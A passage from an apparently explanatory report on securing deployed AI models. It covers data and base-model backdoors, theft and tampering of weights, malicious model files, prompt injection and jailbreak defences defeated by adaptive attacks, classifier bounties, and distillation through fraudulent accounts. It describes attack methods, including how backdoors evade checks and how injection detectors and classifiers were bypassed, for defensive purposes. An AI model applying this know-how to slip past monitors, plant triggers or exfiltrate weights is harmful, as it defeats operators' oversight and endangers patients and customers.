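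A developer could exploit this by planting its own backdoors and then removing them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. Whether that works seems to depend on how similar the backdoors are inside the model, and the developer can't check that for a backdoor it hasn't found. Fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived when the researchers removed other kinds. This suggests the method may work poorly for agents, since the attack that Hu and colleagues studied makes the agent issue a nearly fixed command. The method is promising as research, but a developer that used it today would be adding known backdoors to a model to remove others that might not exist.

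The software firm knows which behaviour it fears, so it could try to work backwards from that behaviour to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by an exact string. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking what the deployed model does

A backdoored agent has to issue the attacker's command before it can do any damage, whatever the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore consider checking the agent's actions more practical than searching for perfectly clean data. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, require a person to confirm risky ones, and have a separate classifier inspect each command before it runs. To do this, the operator needs control of the software around the model,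 but not access to the model's weights or training data.

The discharge assistant takes no actions, but the firm can check its drafts in the same way. Conventional software can compare the medicines in each draft with those in the patient's record and hold back any draft that omits one. The check works whatever caused the omission. It doesn't help if the record is wrong, or if the error is in advice that the record doesn't contain.

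### Screening the 60,000 letters

Suppose 200 clinics each contributed 300 letters. The software firm could screen them, and the model it trains on them, as follows:

| Stage | What to run | What stops the job |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Check each letter's hash and signature against the data register | Any letter that fails or that nobody can account for |
| Before training | Group exact and near copies, then remove the surplus | A group of letters that share an unexplained omission or phrase |
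| Before training | Compare the medicines and allergies in each letter with the patient's record; have a clinician read every mismatch | One deliberate alteration, or 20 mismatches from one clinic |
| Before training | Scan the base model, or obtain the provider's scan results | A suspected trigger that changes the output in repeated tests |
| After training | Draft letters for the same 50 invented patients under each clinic's name | Three or more drafts with a missing medicine at one clinic |
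| After training | Run Localize-and-Detect, with letter writing among the tasks | A new phrase in 60% of responses that the letters don't explain |
| After training | Repeat the base model's safety tests | More harmful answers than the base model gave |

The list should include the safety tests even if every letter is clean, because Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

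Comparing the letters with patient records is likely to be the most useful check, because it tests whether the letters are correct. Some mismatches will be innocent, for instance when a doctor stopped a medicine on the last day. If 2% of letters have an innocent mismatch, clinicians would have to read 1,200 letters, which takes 60 hours at three minutes each. Each clinic would then average six mismatches, and the chance of a given clinic reaching 20 by accident is less than one in 100,000. An attacker who doctored 34 of one clinic's letters would push its total to about 40. Reading letters at random is much less effective, because a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 44% chance of including any of the 34.

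One deliberate alteration is enough reason to stop the job, because whoever made it had access and a motive and may have changed other letters. The firm should find out how it happened before training on any of the letters. If a live model has already used the file, the firm also has an incident to handle.

The test with invented patients uses 10,000 drafts, a quarter of what the assistant produces in a day. With a normal omission rate of one in 1,000, three omissions at the same clinic would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If a backdoor affected 10% of the clinic's letters, the test would find at least three omissions about 89% of the time. If it affected 1%, the test would find that many only about 1% of the time, and the firm would have to rely on the live check of each draft.

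The trigger could also be something other than a clinic's name. A trigger planted in the letters must appear in them in some form, so the firm can repeat the test with the doctors' names and stock phrases that occur there. A trigger in the base model could be anything, so the firm has no such list to test. An attacker who altered a patient's record to match the doctored letter would also defeat the comparison. If a backdoor in the base model changed only the free-text advice, such as when to return to hospital, it could pass every check in the table and the live check. After that, only a clinician who read the draft closely might notice it.

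## Protecting model weights and the servers that run them

Even if a model was trained on clean data, once it is on a server someone could copy its weights, alter them, or use a shared machine to reach another customer's data. Encrypting a hospital's model file stops a thief from reading a stolen disk, but an intruder with permission to write to the storage can still replace the file. A digital signature exposes the replacement but doesn't prevent copying. Neither control prevents the serving software from sending one hospital's request to another hospital's model.

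The operator has no reason to keep the base model's weights secret if the model provider has published them, but it should protect the version tuned on 60,000 letters, which may have memorised details about patients.

### Who and what can read the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known public guidance on weight theft. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing employees to armed break-ins, and attackers have already used most of them against other targets. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years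 after a fix had come out.

An operator should first reduce the number of copies of the weights. RAND recommends keeping them on servers in a few centrally managed places, and never on laptops. The operator encrypts each copy and keeps the keys in a separate system, so that a thief needs both the file and the key.

RAND also suggests limiting how many people have access. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. Two people would have to approve any change to the code that guards the weights. For stronger protection, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before approval, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

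The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The number matters less if most of those people can't read the weights directly. RAND describes three ways to arrange this:

- Researchers use only functions that the security team has approved, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
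- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave.
- They work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or remove electronic devices.

Approving functions takes care, because a user could extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one weight at a time. RAND also acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so they don't work under any of these arrangements. A developer that adopted one of these arrangements would have to replace or rebuild some of its researchers' tools.

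### How far a data limit slows a thief

Weights take up a lot of space, so a thief needs time to move them. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

At 100 megabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 10 megabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

A thief may not need a full copy of the weights. RAND warns that a 4-bit copy still performs well, and that in models made up of many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. A quarter of a 500-gigabyte 4-bit copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take about 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabits a second. RAND therefore advises operators to set limits on data transfer as if the weights were no more than a tenth of their actual size.

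The operator can't set the limit on outgoing data below the platform's legitimate output. For its second-highest level of security, RAND suggests hardware that limits all outgoing data to perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year, which is 50 gigabytes for this model. The assistant for one hospital group writes 40,000 drafts a day. At about 500 tokens per draft and four bytes per token, that is 80 megabytes a day, or 29 gigabytes a year, which is more than half of the allowance.

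A busy commercial platform might produce a million tokens a second, which is 32 megabits a second of plain text. If outbound traffic were limited to that rate, a thief could copy out the full weights in just under three days. Using the whole connection would crowd out customers' answers and attract attention, but using only 5% of it would take about 58 days. The limit gives the operator time to detect the theft, so it is of little use unless someone is watching for it. RAND recommends alerts for sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text.

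A limit on output works better on a server used only for research. RAND's example gives each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, for up to 50 accounts. That could total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model, although RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1% a year. An operator should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts. At 1%, each of the 50 accounts would get about 17 megabytes a month.

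RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first view for research servers and the second for busy public services.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

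| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; hardware login keys; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines; restricted access to weights; two independent layers of defence |
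| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

RAND's security level 2 (SL2) doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them, but it also rules out much ordinary cloud hosting, because the machines that store the weights can't be shared with other organisations. A managed platform that runs several customers' models on the same servers therefore falls short of SL3 as RAND describes it.

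The levels are a rough guide for the most advanced models, not a certification scheme. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is probably more than the software firm in the hospital example could employ. A more realistic aim for its tuned model would be SL2 plus some of SL3's insider controls. The levels also measure only protection against theft, so a developer could reach a high level and still load an altered model.

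RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The public can't tell which level each developer has reached, and a developer's claim to have reached a particular level would be hard to check. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate because this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular, that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with frameworks such as RAND's.

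In 2025, IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a US national effort to reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026 with a first version of requirements for data centres.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the ideas used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to research methods and design knowledge. A limit on outgoing data can't stop a person from passing on some of these in a short conversation.

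### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. It typically works like this:

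1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the operator only the encrypted file.
2. The hardware starts the protected environment and computes a hash of the software inside it.
3. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The owner's key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
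5. If both checks pass, the server sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.

RAND would go further and have the environment generate the key and never release it.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip is running particular software, but not that the software is free of bugs. RAND therefore wants the environment to run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's responses. Confidential computing doesn't stop someone from using those responses to copy the model. The operator can usually also see when requests arrive and how large they are.

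RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models, did not protect against physical attacks. The following year, two research teams broke protections on the main processors that work alongside GPUs by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used a board costing about $50 to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on machines with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) attacked newer machines with less than $1,000 of equipment and extracted keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass the check in step 4.

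Both attacks require physical access to the server, which rules out most outside hackers but not a dishonest technician at the data centre. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will prevent this kind of attack. So a model provider that uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the platform operator's staff still needs locked server racks, cameras and control over who services the machines.

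The slowdown is usually modest. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10% for most typical language-model requests and almost none for large models. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU. The engineering work is likely to be a bigger burden than the slowdown. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Chips from different manufacturers have no common attestation format, managing keys for many machines is complicated, and an operator may not know how to investigate an incident inside an environment it can't inspect.

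### What experts rank highest

For the July 2026 agenda, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible security projects. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, then rules for what AI agents may do. Confidential computing came fourth and a secure weight module eighth. The module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's computation. Gekker and colleagues argue that it would have far fewer weak points than today's protected environments, which depend on dozens of components. Nobody yet knows how to design its interface so that the model's answers don't gradually reveal the weights.

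Confidential computing scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. A public library of security resources came top with 2.29. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

A project therefore scores badly if it is difficult or many others are already working on it. A low score is a reason not to start another similar project from scratch, but using the technology may still be worth the money for an operator.

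Experts rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers counted a 4 as 10 points and a 5 as 100. Confidential computing's average of 42.73 would result if a little over a third of the experts chose 5 and the rest chose 4. With so few experts, one changed vote could move a project several places in the ranking.

Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The agenda declares these interests and names the recommendations that could benefit the companies, including standards for security testing and audits. It does not include confidential computing among those recommendations, although Irregular, under its former name, wrote a paper on it with Anthropic. RAND's experts also strongly supported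 the technology in a 2024 study, but this confirmation is only partly independent because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the study and the agenda.

### Keeping the weights unaltered

The software firm can protect the hospital's model from tampering by signing it. The firm hashes every file in the approved version, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a key that it keeps off the serving machines. Whenever a server loads the model, it verifies the signature, compares hashes of the data it is loading with those in the list, and does not start if either check fails. Hashing a 260-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over two minutes.

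The list should include everything that affects the model's behaviour, such as its settings, tokenizer file, and any extra weights from fine-tuning. Quantizing a model changes its hash, so whoever makes the smaller copy has to test and sign it separately.

A model version still has a valid signature after the firm retires it. An intruder could put Discharge 1.0 back into service, and a server that checked only the signature would accept it. The server should therefore also check the registry for the version the firm currently approves.

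Instead of altering the weights, an intruder could alter the software that checks them. RAND recommends keeping a secure, read-only reference copy of all security software and frequently comparing the running copies with it. CoSAI expects the model-serving operator to protect the model's integrity while it runs, since a check at loading can't detect a later change in memory. The operator can periodically rehash the weights in memory or reload them from the signed file.

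As with dataset hashes, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. If the firm signs a model that already has a backdoor, the model will pass every signature check.

### Keeping customers apart

Giving each customer separate storage and encryption keys protects their files, but customers' jobs may still share machines, networks and memory. A fine-tuning job can be especially risky if the customer supplies the code. The operator should run each customer's jobs in a separate virtual machine and clear the GPU's memory before the next job starts.

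The operator also has to decide how finely to divide the platform. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype that separates users by organisation, project and service. The hospital group might want similar boundaries between its hospitals, so that a mistake at one can't expose patient data at another. Even then, jobs on the same hardware can leak information through small differences in timing, and RAND cites research that demonstrated such a leak between GPUs in one machine. A customer with very sensitive data can pay for its own machines.

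Caches also need to be separated by customer. When two requests begin with the same text, serving software can save the model's intermediate calculations from the first and reuse them to start answering the second sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's text and measure the delay to find out whether it was sent recently. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected caches shared between users at seven providers.

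The operator can prevent this by giving each customer its own cache. The hospital would lose little speed, because its requests all begin with the same instructions and could still reuse the calculations for them. The software firm should put these instructions before any patient data, since the cache can only reuse calculations for requests with identical openings.

### Models that other people upload

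Many platforms let customers upload a model or import one from a public site such as Hugging Face. Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, stores instructions for rebuilding data, and these can include a command to run any function. An attacker could use such a file to steal passwords or take control of the machine before the model answers any requests.

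In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with working malicious code on Hugging Face, though some may have been researchers' experiments. The same year, researchers at the security firm Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, ran it on the site's servers and gained privileges that could have let them reach other customers' models. Hugging Face worked with them to fix the problem.

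Scanners check model files for dangerous commands, but they can miss some, so a clean scan does not prove that a file is safe. In 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their creators had used an unusual form of compression and deliberately broken the files. The hostile commands came first, so they ran before the program reached the damaged part and stopped. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report.

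Operators are safer refusing file formats that can contain code. Safetensors, a widely used alternative, stores only a short description of the data and the numbers themselves, so opening the file doesn't run any code. But some models come with separate program files, which the operator should block or review before use. A safe format also doesn't help the operator detect a backdoor in the weights.

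An operator could handle each upload as follows:

1. Put the files on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data.
2. Scan them, and reject any program files that nobody has reviewed.
3. Convert older formats to safetensors on that machine, then discard the originals.
4. Check the weights for backdoors and test the model.
5. Sign the converted files, and let the serving machines load only signed files.

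Responsibility for removing a malicious model depends on who is running it. On a managed platform, CoSAI expects the model-serving operator to prevent malicious files from running, so the operator has to block the file and stop any job that uses it. On rented machines, the customer runs the serving software and has to remove the model, although the operator can suspend a machine that is attacking others. A public site can delete its own copy but not those that people have already downloaded. Each platform operator therefore needs to search its storage for the file's hash and for any converted or fine-tuned versions. Those versions have different hashes, so the operator can find them only through their lineage records. If the original file ever ran, the operator should also replace every password and key that the machine running it could reach.

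## Defending the model against hostile requests

Besides jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents, a platform has to deal with altered inputs and mass querying. In an altered-input attack, someone changes an image or text so slightly that people don't notice, but the model gives the wrong answer. In mass querying, a competitor collects the model's answers in bulk to train its own model.

Researchers studied altered inputs in image recognition long before chatbots were common. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the attack as a search for a small change δ to an input X:

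maximise error(F(X + δ), correct answer), with the size of δ no greater than ε

F is the model, and ε limits the change to an amount people don't notice. At the hospital group, a clinic that wanted its patients seen sooner could alter a few pixels in its scans so that the software firm's referral sorter classed them as urgent. The clinic might not need the model's weights. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compare, 36 assumed an attacker who could only send queries.

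The platform operator and the application developer have different information about each kind of request:

| Hostile request | What the platform operator can see and stop | What only the application can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The whole exchange and the account's other requests; it can refuse, cut off the answer or suspend the account | Decide which subjects its users need; identify the person |
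| Hidden instructions | The combined text, and sometimes suspicious wording in it | Record where each passage came from; limit what the model can reach; ask a person to confirm actions |
| Altered input | The input itself, and long runs of nearly identical queries | Compare the result with other records; send doubtful cases to a person |
| Mass querying | Volume, timing, payment details and similar prompts across accounts | Notice a stolen access key or a user who resells access |

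The operator receives the doctor's request and the scanned referral as one text, so it can't tell which words came from a stranger unless the software firm marks them. Microsoft therefore describes a second safety system in the application, which inspects the material in each request and the traffic to and from plugins and data sources. A customer that relies only on the platform's filter doesn't have this protection.

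### Training the model and marking trusted text

Model providers train their models to refuse forbidden requests, but this training does little to stop people who are determined to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of jailbreak attempts on a version of Anthropic's Claude protected only by its safety training, which blocked 14% of them. The test was hard because the researchers had already dropped attempts that failed on a model with no safety training.

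An application can also help the model tell instructions from data. Spotlighting puts markers around the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. On a standard set of injection attempts, the attack success rate against these defences was as low as 1%. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used software that kept revising its attacks based on the results, and the rate rose above 95% for both defences.

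The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks like this. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Some of the new results were:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known injections | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
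| Training on known jailbreaks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Second run without the user's request | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets. The software that attacked the detectors received a confidence score after each attempt, which an operator has no reason to give users. But more than 500 people in an online contest had only limited information about the systems, and between them they broke every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

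*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two established defences against altered inputs. Adversarial training generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model the correct answers to them. Random smoothing averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of an input, so that a change tuned to one exact image has less effect. Smoothing over 20 copies means running the model 20 times. These defences typically require full access to the model, so a customer with only an API usually can't apply adversarial training. The software firm could instead have a nurse read each referral that the sorter marks as urgent.

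### Limiting what a misled model can do

Since neither training nor marking reliably stops injection, the software firm should assume that some attempts will succeed. The discharge assistant only needs to read one patient's record, so it should have no tools for sending email or opening web pages. A hidden instruction to send the record elsewhere would then fail. The instruction could still spoil the draft, so the firm compares the medicines in each draft with those in the record.

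If the firm later lets the assistant book appointments, it can split the work between two calls to the model. The first call reads the referral and fills in fixed fields, such as the clinic and the date, and ordinary software rejects any invalid entry. The second call can use the booking tool but receives only those fields, so an instruction hidden in the referral would never reach it. The hidden instruction could still cause the first call to enter a wrong date, so a clinician should confirm the booking.

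The operator usually can't design these limits because it doesn't know what the application is for. If it hosts the tools, it can log every call and let customers require confirmation for particular actions.

The operator can also limit how many requests each account sends, which slows down attackers who need many attempts. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated method that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need more than eight months to send them, but 256 accounts could do it in a day, so the operator also needs to know which accounts are controlled by the same attacker.

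### Classifiers on requests and answers

A request classifier is a separate model that scores a request, an answer or both for forbidden content, and the platform blocks anything that scores above a threshold. To train its classifiers, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generates examples of each, and software then translates them, rephrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's first version had one classifier for requests and another that rescored the answer after every token, so the platform could stop an answer partway through.

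The 2025 results come from two versions of this system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

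Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version had not gone through the same human testing. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

The first generation had two weaknesses. Attackers could spread a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that looked innocent when read without the question. These methods often made the model's answers worse. In one test, a model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the quality of answers less.

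Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with this by scoring each answer together with its request. That took more compute, so they added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. For one 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide what to block.

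The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
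| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running one of its larger models. The improvement in refusals depends on which earlier design is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop from the rebuilt first generation is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final system.

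The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the rebuilt first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two-stage version's rate, the average would be 1.7. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours of testing. All these results come from the company that built the system.

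The classifiers in these comparisons cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a request for help with fraud. A refusal rate of 0.05% would block about 20 of the hospital's 40,000 drafts a day. The real number could be higher because the 2025 classifiers refused more harmless questions about chemistry than about other subjects, and discharge letters contain many drug names. The software firm should test any filter on old letters before relying on it.

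Only a party that runs the model can use a probe, since an API doesn't normally return the model's internal numbers. Fine-tuning changes those numbers, so the operator should test the probe again on the hospital's tuned model.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a platform receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

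Real alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real: 950 ÷ 10,950 ≈ 8.7%

As with filters for poisoned documents, most alarms are false because the real targets are so rare.

If the operator blocks every flagged request automatically, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests a day and still lets through 50 hostile ones. That may be acceptable for weapons questions, where a missed request could be very harmful and most users who are wrongly refused can rephrase. At the hospital group, the same error rate would block 40 letters a day. When a letter is blocked, the platform should return a clear error so that a clinician writes it by hand. Deleting the flagged sentences would be much more dangerous, because the draft might still look complete.

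Reviewing every alarm by hand would take about 550 hours a day at three minutes each, or nearly 70 people working eight-hour shifts. More than nine in ten of the requests they read would be harmless, and some would contain patients' details. Reviewers also can't undo an answer the platform has already sent.

A second classifier can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 900 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 90% are real. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. Similar classifiers tend to be wrong about the same requests, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

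The operator can also combine alarms from the same account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and 50 of those accounts send all the hostile requests. The operator investigates any account with three or more alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, a harmless account has about a 1 in 900,000 chance of reaching three alarms, so the operator would wrongly investigate fewer than one account a day on average. It would almost certainly find all 50 hostile accounts.

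In practice, false alarms cluster in particular accounts. A toxicology laboratory might trigger several every morning, and the software firm's single account, which sends 40,000 requests a day, would average 40 false alarms a day. The operator should adjust the threshold for volume and have a person look at the account before suspending it. The firm can help by attaching an anonymous code for each clinician to every request, so that the operator could report one suspicious user without cutting off the whole hospital group.

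Attackers can avoid this check by sending each hostile request from a different account. A thousand accounts that each raised one alarm would be hard to pick out among nearly 10,000 harmless accounts that also raised one. The operator then has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment cards, network addresses, timing or wording.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A competitor that distils someone else's model may get much of its ability without getting its weights, and each request the competitor sends can look ordinary.

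In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Many of the requests concerned coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, the developers used resellers to get round its ban on commercial access from China, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

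The 16 million exchanges average only about 670 per account. Lawfare describes a later accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send, so a rate limit low enough to stop this traffic would also stop ordinary customers.

Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. It noticed very similar prompts on a few valuable subjects, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

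None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. TechRadar later reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied them and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the Chinese government's reply to later accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The ministry called the claims baseless and accused the US of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

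Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the companies considered the practice a breach of their terms of service. She described it as one example of the wider misuse that providers already try to detect. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the accusers also face widespread complaints about training on other people's work without permission.

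Large-scale distillation of American models has probably taken place. Just Security cites similar reports from Google and from Microsoft's security researchers. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). But the American companies compete with those they accuse, the agencies belong to one side of the dispute, and outsiders can't check the account records behind Anthropic's attributions. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls that it already supported. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

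The agencies advise operators to look for unusual accounts, compare each subscription with its usage and share information with other companies. ExecutiveGov reports that they also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. But if the operator mistook the software firm's 40,000 similar requests a day for distillation, it could start returning slightly worse discharge letters without telling anyone. The firm's contract should prohibit this and require the operator to refuse suspicious requests openly.

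Even good detection misses answers that attackers obtain second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. The operator would see only normal use by the original customers.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

A fixed list of old attacks is useful for checking that a known problem hasn't returned, but it is little help in finding new ones. If 300 attempts chosen at random from such a list all fail, the success rate for attacks of that type could still be about 1%. The result also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by studying each failure and changing the next attempt. Testers should therefore know how the defence works and be free to revise their attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend using people as well as software.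 On a selected set of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time.

A claim that nobody broke a defence means little without details of the testing effort. A test report should give the number of testers, their hours and attempts, their access and knowledge, any reward, what counted as success, and how answers were judged. In the 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants often gained points by rewording questions into harmless ones or producing very long answers, which exploited the automated scoring instead of beating the classifiers. A person should therefore check the most important results.

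The test should cover the whole service as customers use it, because testing the classifier alone can miss faults in the software around it. One apparent universal jailbreak in the bounty came from a fault in the serving software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

For the discharge assistant, the software firm might give three testers a full description of the defences, 100 hours, and 50,000 automated attempts to hide instructions in scanned referrals. An attack would succeed if a draft passed the firm's checks despite leaving out an allergy or including a planted phrase. The firm would fix what the testers found and save every successful attack.

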